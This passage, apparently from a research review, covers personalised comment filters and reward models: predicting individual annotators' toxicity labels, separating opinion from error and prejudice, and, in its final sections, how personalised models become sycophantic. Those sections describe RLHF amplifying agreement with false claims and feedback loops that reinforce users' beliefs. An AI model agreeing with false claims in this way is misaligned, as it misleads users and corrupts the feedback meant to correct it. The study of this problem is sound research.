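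| Information about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The poor result for IDs reflects the model's limitations more than the importance of identity. The dataset had no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned a number to each distinct set of answers. Adding this number to the full answers gives the model no new information, yet it raised the error from 0.69 to 0.74, so RoBERTa evidently had trouble using the numbers. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that language models are better suited to meaningful text than to arbitrary categories. They also report that the jury learning system of Gordon and colleagues reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset with demographics and IDs, compared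 with 0.81 without IDs.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues also wrote annotator IDs as text, and the IDs worked. But their model was about 65 times larger and had to distinguish at most 1,481 people, compared with 17,280 in the toxicity data. They also had more labels per person. Annotators supplied between 29 and 35 training labels each on four of the five tasks and far more on the fifth, while each person in the toxicity data rated only about 20 comments.

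The profiles may also have worked partly by identifying individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person. Fleisig and colleagues divided the data by comment, so most people in the test set had probably also supplied training labels. A full set of answers could then identify someone whose labels were in the training data, in a form that RoBERTa could use more easily than an ID number. Their study doesn't test people absent from training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that profiles fail for new annotators.

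One of their results is harder to explain in this way. A model given only a person's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem had an error of 0.79, as low as with all the demographics. Groups defined by these answers had 31 members on average, but their sizes varied so much that a typical annotator must have shared a group with several hundred others, too many for the answers to identify one person. However, models given only gender or only political leaning had errors of about 1.0, clearly worse than with no information. Adding an irrelevant sentence shouldn't raise the error that much, so differences of around 0.1 may partly reflect how well each model happened to train.

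The three-question profile is still the most promising for Farah. It takes seconds to complete, and one of its questions is directly about her attitude to toxic comments. Testing it on new people would show whether it works.

### Group differences and single people

Groups can judge texts differently even when people's attributes fail to predict their individual judgements. *P1SCO* (2026) analysed more than 28,000 labels for ten social dimensions of online interactions. Gender, age, political ideology, nationality and personality all significantly predicted which labels people chose, and people from the same demographic group agreed more with each other than with annotators in general.

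A statistically significant difference between groups can be of little help in predicting one person's ratings. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times higher for LGBTQ+ participants than for others, with other factors held constant. Suppose a participant who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 40% chance of rating a comment toxic. The odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.10, or a chance of 52%. This gap would be noticeable across thousands of ratings. But for Farah, who is LGBTQ+, a filter that used this information would change its prediction from "not toxic" to "toxic" and be right 52% of the time instead of 48%. If the first chance were 30%, hers would be 41%, and the prediction would stay "not toxic".

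Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Hu and Collier which suggests that such small effects are typical. In several datasets, including three of the five that Orlikowski and colleagues used, annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in labels. The effects can be larger when a text concerns the characteristic itself, as with comments about race. A profile might therefore help with some kinds of comment even if it adds almost nothing on average.

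### A cut-off fitted to twenty ratings

Labels show how Farah herself judges comments, but she may be willing to give only a few. With so few labels, it makes sense to estimate very little about her. The personal cut-off on Perspective's toxicity score is an extreme case, since it requires estimating only one number.

Kumar and colleagues fitted a cut-off to each participant's 20 ratings and also tried a shared one for each demographic group. Personal cut-offs matched people's wishes 68% of the time, compared with 37% for a single cut-off for everyone. Group cut-offs matched them at most 44% of the time when set by age, 41% by level of religious belief and 40% by gender. Cut-offs set by political affiliation did no better than the single cut-off, and those set by race did slightly worse.

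A group's cut-off is based on far more ratings than a personal one, so chance affects it less. As noted earlier, the researchers seem to have tested each personal cut-off on the same ratings they used to choose it, which matters a great deal with only 20 ratings. Suppose a user wants to hide ten of twenty comments, and the filter's scores are unrelated to those wishes. The cut-off that best fits the twenty decisions will still match 62% of them on average, but only 50% of decisions about new comments. Kumar and colleagues optimised the F1 score instead of the number of matches, so these percentages don't apply exactly to their study. Even so, a large part of the apparent advantage of personal cut-offs over demographic ones could be an artefact of testing on the same ratings.

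The fitted values also suggest that 20 ratings may be too few to estimate even one number reliably. For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off was zero, which hides every comment. Some may have wanted that, but others probably rated a batch in which the comments they disliked happened to have low scores.

### Reading what a person has written

People who have never labelled anything may have written a lot. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge whether the poster behaved badly. They used these verdicts as labels and had about 210,000 from 13,000 people, or about 16 per person.

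Each verdict came with a comment. To represent a person, the researchers took the comments that person had written about other conflicts, turned each into a vector with a language model, and averaged the vectors. A classifier then received this average and the title of the new post. Adding a new person requires no training, because the average can be computed as soon as they have written comments.

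For people absent from training, the averages gave a macro F1 score of 83.2, compared with 81.1 for a model given only an ID. A new person's ID carries no information, so the writing added roughly 2.1 points. When the people had appeared in training but the conflicts were new, the scores were only 56.2 and 55.0. Always answering that the poster did nothing wrong would have been right 71% of the time in that test, more often than any of the models.

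The gap between the two tests is large because, when the model was tested on new people, it had often already seen other people's verdicts on the same post and could largely repeat the prevailing opinion. Farah's filter must classify new comments for a new person, and neither test combines new people with new posts. Plepi and colleagues explain that so many people had commented on the same posts that they couldn't split the data by both person and post without discarding some of it.

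This writing was also related to the task. Plepi and colleagues removed the explicit verdicts from the comments, but people were still explaining how they judged somebody's behaviour, so a reader could often guess the verdict. Farah's emails or restaurant reviews would probably reveal much less about her view of toxic comments.

How a model uses a person's writing also matters. Another version placed randomly chosen comments by the person before the post instead of averaging all their comments. It scored 41.2 for new people, the score a model would get by giving everyone the same verdict.

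### Choosing what to ask

If Farah will label only ten comments, a developer can use active learning to choose the most informative ones. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, selects items whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. This works well when the uncertainty comes from not knowing the user, but less well when the text itself is ambiguous.

Suppose Farah is equally likely to be a strict or a lenient reader, and the filter can show her one of three comments to label. The table shows how often readers of each type would label each comment toxic.

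| Comment | Strict readers | Lenient readers | Prediction for Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 95% | 90% | 0.925 |
| Friendly swearing | 90% | 20% | 0.55 |
| An unclear joke | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the joke, because its prediction is exactly 0.5. But both types of reader are equally likely to call the joke toxic, so Farah's label would leave the odds at 1:1. Her label for the swearing would be much more informative. As with Dev earlier, "harmless" would make the odds 8:1 that she is lenient, while "toxic" would make them 4.5:1 that she is strict. It is therefore better to ask about comments that the types of reader she might be would label differently. Finding such comments requires a model of how people differ, which a developer can build from the original annotators' labels.

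PReF applies a similar idea to reward models when it selects questions for a new user.

### Filters that users build themselves

Farah could also state directly what she wants to hide. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly university students, to build a filter for YouTube comments in three ways. The comments came from three videos about gun control on a left-leaning news channel. Each participant first marked 100 of them "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal test set. They then had 15 minutes with each system:

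- In the first, participants labelled examples. A simple classifier learned from the labels and used uncertainty sampling to choose the next batch.
- In the second, they wrote rules, such as hiding every comment that contains both an insult and the name of a party.
- In the third, they described unwanted comments in plain language, and could add examples. GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, applied the description.

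Descriptions produced the best filters, with F1 scores 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than rules. Filters built from descriptions reached 95% of their best score within five minutes on average. Participants looked at 53 comments while writing descriptions, compared with 133 when labelling and 127 when writing rules, which matters to people who want to avoid reading abuse.

The advantage came almost entirely from recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches. Recall was 0.21 higher than with labelling, but accuracy was about the same for all three systems. The filters based on descriptions must therefore have hidden about one more comment that people wanted to keep for each additional unwanted one they caught. Some participants would accept that trade, but others worried more about losing harmless comments or ending up in an echo chamber.

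The experiment doesn't show that 133 labels contain less information than a short description. The labels trained a simple classifier that had no data from other people, while the descriptions went to a large language model that had already learned broadly what insults and threats are. A model trained on many annotators could start with much of that knowledge and use Farah's labels only to learn how she differs from them. Wang and colleagues kept the three kinds of input separate to compare them, and didn't test labels in such a model.

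Labelling suited people who recognised unwanted comments when they saw them but couldn't say what the comments had in common. Participants also found it less demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. It failed when people knew what they wanted to remove but had no examples to label, as happened to one participant who wanted to remove calls for violence. Rules worked best for blocking a specific subject, such as a bombing. When the researchers asked which system people would choose in real life, they found no significant preference.

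Descriptions were hard to improve after the first few minutes. Participants struggled to explain the difference between a mild insult and a cruel one, and GPT-4 tended to interpret their wishes too broadly. Many then pasted in comments that the filter had got wrong, effectively returning to labelling, but within a prompt. Four people added more than five comments. Current models would probably follow a description more closely, but a user must still be able to describe which comments to filter and which to keep. A practical filter could start from Farah's description and ask her to label a few comments near the boundary between the two.

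### Testing on users instead of annotators

Testing on people who also supplied training labels is a reasonable way to study disagreement, but it doesn't show how well a filter would serve people like Farah. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola et al., 2025) therefore separates annotators, who supply most of the training data, from users, and tests predictions only for users.

A model given a user's profile can attempt predictions before the user has labelled anything, but a model given only an ID needs some of the user's labels first. The framework allows these labels to be included in the training data, as if the user had joined before the launch, or supplied after training, as they would be for Farah's filter. The standard version also keeps the test texts out of the training data, which closes the loophole in the Reddit study. Like Mokhberian and colleagues, Lo and colleagues average scores by person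 as well as over all labels.

The table gives F1 scores over all labels under these rules. The first three columns are for fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the last two are for Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. In the last column, the prompt contains five of the user's labels, chosen because their texts resemble the new one.

| Dataset and judgement | RoBERTa: text only | RoBERTa: profile, no labels | RoBERTa: ID and a few labels | Llama: text only | Llama: five labels |
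|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC: irony | 55.5 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| BREXIT: abusive language | 56.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 33.0 |
| MHS: hate speech | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 | 62.6 |
| MD-Agreement: offensive tweets | 66.5 | – | 66.5 | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| DICES: safety of chatbot conversations | 34.0 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 29.0 | 35.5 |

For RoBERTa, neither a profile nor a few labels helped noticeably on the first four datasets. BREXIT has only six people, so its scores depend heavily on which of them were users. But on the safety data, profiles added six points and a few labels added nine. However, when the text-only model could train on other people's labels for the same conversations, its score rose by ten points, to 44.0. Profiles then added only 1.3 points, which is closer to what Orlikowski and colleagues found for new annotators when they allowed the same overlap.

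Putting five of the user's labels in the prompt improved Llama's predictions on four of the five datasets and those of Mixtral, another language model, on three. However, the baseline prompt contained no examples, so the labels could have helped by showing how people in general use the categories. Five labels from a different user would have made a better control. On all four yes-or-no datasets, RoBERTa did better from the text alone than either language model did with five of the user's labels. A developer with plenty of labels from other people might therefore serve Farah better at first by training an ordinary classifier on them than by putting five of her labels in a prompt.

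## Telling a person's perspective from error and prejudice

In every test described so far, a prediction is correct if it matches the label a person gave. But a label can reflect more than the person's opinion. Dev might avoid the ends of a rating scale, misread the instructions, click without reading, or mind an insult less when it targets a group he dislikes. A model trained to reproduce his labels will learn whichever of these habits recur across texts.

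Chew and colleagues give an example of an error that looks just like an opinion. Two annotators think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it and marks "Whatever you say, boss" as harmless every time. That annotator's labels are as consistent as a considered view would be, but they are wrong by the annotator's own standard.

### Four causes of the same label rate

Suppose Dev, Eli and two new annotators, Greta and Hugo, label the same 100 comments. Twenty comments insult immigrants, twenty insult other people and sixty are harmless. Each annotator calls 20 comments toxic, but they do so for different reasons.

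| Annotator | Reason | Insults to immigrants called toxic | Other insults called toxic | Harmless comments called toxic | Same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Thinks only cruel insults are toxic | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Eli | Thinks the instructions ask only about cruel insults | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Greta | Clicks at random, choosing "toxic" a fifth of the time | 4 | 4 | 12 | 68% |
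| Hugo | Does not mind insults to immigrants | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A model that records only how often each person says "toxic", as the annotation embedding does, represents all four identically. A model that also takes the text into account can separate Greta and Hugo from Dev, but it cannot separate Dev from Eli because their labels are the same, and more labels of the same kind would not help. Even if it predicted both men's labels perfectly, it would hide the same comments for both, although Eli would have wanted the milder insults hidden too had he understood the question.

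Greta's case is misleading in another way. The best prediction for her is always "not toxic", which is right 80% of the time, so her filter hides nothing and she looks like a very tolerant reader.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking Greta the same question twice exposes her random answering, because her two answers match only 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. Researchers call this check intra-annotator agreement, but few use it. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

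The researchers then ran the check themselves, choosing texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people in the United States labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later.

| Judgement | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one text implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
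| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

On average, people changed about a quarter of their answers. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of them and the least consistent 67.5%.

The gap between the two columns indicates how much there is to personalise. For yes-or-no labels, if a person's two answers are independent, the gap equals the average squared difference between two people's probabilities of saying "yes". For offensiveness the gap is 0.061, so two people's probabilities typically differ by about 0.25. Ana's and Dev's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.15, differ by 0.75, which would give a gap of 0.56. Stable differences between people on these texts were therefore much smaller than the difference between Ana and Dev, even though the researchers had picked texts that divide people.

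Self-agreement also limits how accurate a model can appear. If someone calls a comment offensive with probability 0.85, the best prediction is right 85% of the time, and two answers from that person match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Self-agreement of about 74% could therefore mean that the best possible accuracy is 85%. But if people had firm views on half the texts and chose at random on the rest, they would agree with themselves 75% of the time, and no model could exceed 75% accuracy. For the offensiveness labels, the limit must lie between 74% and 85%, so a model that scores 80% on such texts may already be as accurate as possible.

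The limit is higher for easier material. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert analysed the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin and made the same decision more than 99% of the time when a phrase recurred. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators twice tagged errors in the same Italian descriptions of video clips. Their self-agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing to 0.19 for missing names. Giving each person a single consistency score can obscure differences this large between kinds of judgement.

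People can change their answers without being careless. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels changed in a regular way, with a similar sequence starting one step earlier or later. Annotators also learn as they work, which is why *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares their labels for the same texts before and after practice. If Dev's later labels differ because he has thought harder about swearing, a model should follow them.

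Repeating a question soon afterwards has the opposite problem, since people may remember their first answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) avoids repetition by checking whether a person's comparisons are consistent with each other. Somebody who prefers reply A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This check suits reward models, which learn from such comparisons.

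Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that self-agreement would also help identify real differences of perspective. If people disagree with one another but each is consistent, the text is presumably open to different opinions. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or the labelling poor. Only 14.5% of the texts had people who disagreed with one another but were each consistent. When two language researchers classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement scores. The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, which may partly explain this result. Still, consistent disagreement has not been shown to indicate a considered view, and Eli and Hugo would both pass the test.

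### Control items and group answers

A control item has an answer that any attentive reader would give. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, and some pairs were identical. Anyone who rates two identical responses as different is probably not reading them. The study also repeated pairs after a delay, in reverse order, to check that ratings were stable.

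Control items would catch Greta but not Eli, who reads carefully. They also work only where no sincere person would disagree. A developer who used a mild insult as a control item, with "toxic" as the correct answer, would exclude Dev for his opinion. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues therefore estimate an annotator's quality from self-consistency instead of agreement with others.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but allows each group of annotators its own correct answer. It assumes that an annotator gives the group's answer with probability θ and otherwise answers carelessly. In simulations with a 20% minority, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one correct answer for everybody. On real politeness ratings, classifiers trained on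 the cleaned labels predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on all the labels, but on offensiveness ratings there was no significant difference.

The method can protect a minority group's view but not an individual's. Suppose Dev sincerely disagrees with his group on 40% of comments, and careless answers split evenly between two labels. Half of careless answers would then contradict the group, so the model would estimate that Dev was careless on 80% of comments. It would set his θ at 0.2 and discount most of his differences from the group.

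### Written reasons and a second look

Asking people to explain their labels can reveal differences that the labels don't show. Dev might explain a label with "rude, but fair in an argument", and Eli might explain the same label with "rude, but not what you asked about". *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found such differences behind identical labels in about 13% of its data, in which people judged whether one text implies another. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label.

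In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the first text in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons for every item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

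The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it accept their own reason for it on a second look. In one item, the first text suggests that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Most of the others therefore considered the label valid even though the annotator who gave it had judged it an error.

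Annotators stood by 89% of their own reasons. Removing the reasons they rejected raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the disagreement remained even when people could withdraw their mistakes. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that peers accepted, but this filter favours shared views by design.

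Annotators may have withdrawn some labels that weren't errors. Reading other people's reasons before judging their own could have changed their minds, and some may have rejected a clumsy explanation for a label they still believed. The second look also can't detect a misunderstanding the annotator still has, so Eli would uphold his labels until somebody explained the question to him.

Chew and colleagues analysed the same data using both definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, partly because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations. When an error meant a label that its author later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People evidently stood by their readings of ambiguous texts even when others disagreed. Under this second definition, errors also depended far more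 on the annotator than on the item. They take this as evidence for individual truths, but with four annotators it could equally reflect how severely each judged their own work. They also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both texts.

These findings affect the results of the 2025 competition described earlier. Leonardelli and colleagues used only the first-round labels, and annotators later did not uphold the reasons for about one in nine of them. A system could therefore gain credit for predicting a label that the annotator would withdraw. The organisers say that predicting individual labels captures annotators' "bias and perspective", and the score for this task does not distinguish the two.

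A language model could help by finding labels worth a second look. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 assess the reasons behind each label. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors. About 15 would be expected by chance, and the researchers found 47 when they used the annotators' peers instead of GPT-4. Current models would probably do better. A developer could use one to pick out the doubtful labels and ask only about those.

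### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Concern about models that pick up annotators' habits predates most work on personalisation. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which annotators wrote the examples themselves. Adding the writer's ID to BERT's input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one text implies another.

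BERT could also identify some writers from their text. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. When the researchers tested the question-answering model on questions by people absent from training, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether some writers' questions were just harder, they moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, the third dataset, so much of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with the writer. On MNLI, which had far more examples and writers, accuracy changed only marginally.

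Annotators who only label other people's comments leave no writing style in the text, so these results don't transfer directly to comment filters. They are more relevant to chat assistants, whose users write the questions. Even without an ID, a reward model might identify Dev from his phrasing and predict the kind of reply he usually picks. Geva and colleagues treated such learning as a flaw because a question-answering model should work for anybody's questions. A personalised model is meant to learn this way, but higher accuracy can come from Dev's habits as easily as from his views.

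### Racial attitudes in toxicity ratings

Prejudice is the hardest cause to deal with, because the person may hold it firmly and apply it consistently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how prejudice relates to labels. In the first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then completed questionnaires about their beliefs, including an established scale of racist attitudes that measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

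People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, and less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The scale therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average racism ratings. Political conservatism correlated less strongly with racism ratings, at −0.44. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rating them 3.59.

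The second study resembled ordinary data collection, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, each rated by six people. Annotators who scored higher for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less toxic, although the association looked weaker. That may be because the researchers reduced each scale to one question and each person rated a different set of posts. Conservative annotators and those who scored high for racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter that reproduced both tendencies would show its user anti-Black comments and hide harmless ones by Black writers.

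Later findings on which characteristics matter are mixed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except the one from Sap and colleagues, where racial attitudes had mattered more than race. *Who and What?* (2026) compared many characteristics and found that only two predicted toxicity ratings in all three of its data splits: whether a person was fine with seeing the post being rated, and whether they wanted it removed. Both are close to toxicity ratings themselves, so they predict labels well but don't explain them.

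In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) trained personalised classifiers on data of this kind, a 2019 corpus for studying racial bias in which 819 people rated about 14 tweets each. They measured success by how closely the classifiers reproduced each person's ratings. They describe one of their measures, an F1 score averaged over annotators, as testing whether a model treats every annotator fairly, so a model that corrects an annotator's prejudice would count as treating that annotator unfairly.

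### Bias in personal and majority labels

Critics of personalisation can fairly object that it gives prejudiced users filters that share their prejudices. Defenders can reply that majority labels also contain prejudice, and that merging individual labels hides it.

How good the reply is depends on how common the prejudice is. Suppose 30% of annotators would call an anti-Black comment harmless, and five annotators chosen at random vote on it. The chance that at least three call it harmless is 16%. If 60% of annotators would call it harmless, the chance is 68%. Voting therefore reduces the influence of a prejudice that a minority of annotators hold and increases the influence of one that a majority hold. In the 30% case, personal filters would show the comment to 30% of readers, compared with an average of 16% under voting.

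Errors also affect different people under the two approaches. When a vote wrongly leaves a comment visible, everybody sees it, including Black readers who would have chosen to hide it. Personal filters let those readers hide it, so mainly the readers who don't object will see it. This advantage disappears when a prejudiced filter hides comments instead of showing them. If Hugo's filter hides posts in African American English, their writers lose a reader, whatever they or anyone else would have chosen.

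There is evidence that a shared score can favour prejudiced readers. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. This doesn't show that Perspective's annotators were prejudiced, because the anti-Black posts in the first study contained no swearwords, and a classifier that relied heavily on swearing would also have scored them too low. Crude and prejudiced readings can produce the same output, just as Dev and Eli gave the same labels.

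Individual labels make prejudice easier to find in the data. Anyone with Hugo's labels can see that he called all twenty insults to other people toxic and none of the insults to immigrants. That pattern disappears when several people's labels are combined by a vote. An embedding also hides it among hundreds of numbers, and nobody will inspect the filters of a million users by hand. A developer could test each model automatically by changing the target of an insult and checking whether the prediction changes. A difference wouldn't prove prejudice, though, because somebody may reasonably think that an insult does more harm to a group that already suffers abuse.

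### Whose standard should correct a label

The best reason to correct a label is that the person who gave it would want it corrected. Eli's case is simple because the developer can explain the question and ask him again. The annotator who misses sarcasm is harder to help. A filter that hid sarcastic comments would serve that person's wishes, but it would contradict their labels and so score worse on every test of individual prediction described so far.

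Other people's judgement is a weaker basis for correction. In the newspaper-insert example, most peers would have kept a label that its author withdrew. Correcting Dev whenever his peers disagree would also bring back the majority label, which he installed a personal filter to avoid.

Hugo would uphold his labels, so his own standard gives no grounds for correcting them. Any case for overriding him must rest on harm to others, and it is stronger when his filter hides harmless posts by members of a minority than when it only shows him insults. A developer can override him openly by publishing a rule that limits what any personal filter may do. The model would still estimate P(y | x, a) as accurately as it can, and the developer would apply the rule afterwards. Changing Hugo's labels before training would also alter what he sees, but it would present the developer's judgement as Hugo's and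 leave him no published rule to contest.

A developer might instead ask Hugo to reconsider. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had annotators reflect on how their own position shaped their judgements, which nudged some of them to change their views. It also left them emotionally exposed. So asking someone what they really think can change their answer, and the developer who writes the question influences how it changes.

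## When a personalised model agrees with its user

A developer can change Hugo's answer by asking him to reconsider, and a model that has learned from his labels might change it without asking. His labels shape the model, and the model's outputs affect what he sees, which may influence the labels he gives next. If those new labels match the model's predictions, they seem to confirm both the model and his earlier labels, even if he gave the earlier ones carelessly. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), which introduces a method for learning a user's preferences over time, warns that such a loop could strengthen inaccurate or harmful beliefs. This is a form of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user when it should correct or question them.

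### Three links in the loop

If people choose replies that match what they already believe, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a language model on such a reward increases sycophancy when, before this training, agreement is more common among the model's high-scoring replies than among its replies overall. Suppose 30 of 100 possible replies to a false claim agree with it, but 6 of the 10 highest-scoring ones do. Training that favours the top ten moves the rate of agreement from 30% towards 60%.

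The second link runs from the model to what the user sees, and a filter has this link by design. If Farah marks a few friendly comments as toxic by mistake and the filter then hides similar ones, she gets no chance to correct the mistake. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares this risk to missing ratings in recommender systems.

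A chat assistant can lose evidence in a similar way. Suppose it agrees with false claims with probability p and otherwise corrects them, and Dev chooses between two independently generated replies. His choice can show whether he prefers agreement or correction only if the pair contains one of each, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability falls from 50% when p is 0.5 to 18% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.98, so an assistant that agrees more often gives Dev fewer chances to show that he prefers correction.

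Two experiments have measured the third link, from outputs to new labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers mark themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without help, majorities of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a rise from 43.9% to 71.5% among expert annotators.

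Part of the increase may be a real improvement, since a suggestion can alert someone to a theme they overlooked. But the increase also makes the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A filter could also look more accurate than it is if a developer tested it on labels its user gave after seeing its decisions.

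Neither experiment used a personalised model, and a direct suggestion probably influences people more than a filter's decisions do. Researchers have measured the links separately, with different people and tasks, so their results don't show how strongly one person's labels would reinforce themselves over several rounds.

### Preferences and false claims

A personalised model can go along with its user's preferences, but it should correct factual claims that are wrong. Suppose a user named Dev likes a clear recommendation about a job offer. The assistant can give him one, but it should correct him if he wrongly says that the salary is above the going rate.

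In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's claim, preference or view of themselves when a good reply would have corrected, qualified or resisted it. To grade each reply, a language model first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then places the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply is graded as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 replies.

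In one example, a landlord has ignored black mould for months and a tenant's daughter has become ill. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. A good reply sympathises with the tenant's justified anger but objects to the fake reviews. A measure that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalise this reply for its sympathy.

A comment filter is mostly meant to match its user's judgement. If a user doesn't mind an insult, showing it to them doesn't endorse a false claim. The filter would make a claim only if it labelled the comment harmless to everyone.

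### Agreement in people's choices

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first checked whether people favour replies that agree with them. They graded three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply; Chatbot Arena, in which visitors to a public website vote; and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset on which personal weights had not improved on a shared reward.

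| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Preferred reply agrees less | Gap in points | Both agree equally | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The pressure towards agreement is weak overall, and much of it is harmless. The gap was over 14 points in the first two datasets for valid factual claims, where agreement is right. But Chatbot Arena had an even larger gap, 23.4 points, for invalid claims about moral or personal conflicts. In Community Alignment, the gap for these claims was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. These figures combine many people's choices, so they don't show whether a few individuals strongly favour agreement.

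A user who always picks the accurate reply can still teach a model to agree too much. Suppose Dev picks this way and nine out of ten of his claims are true. He then picks the reply that agrees with him nine times out of ten. A reward model that cannot check his claims would learn to score the agreeing reply 2.2 higher, the gap that corresponds to a 90% chance of being chosen in the Bradley-Terry formula. It would apply the same gap when his claim is false, so his assistant would learn to agree with false claims too.

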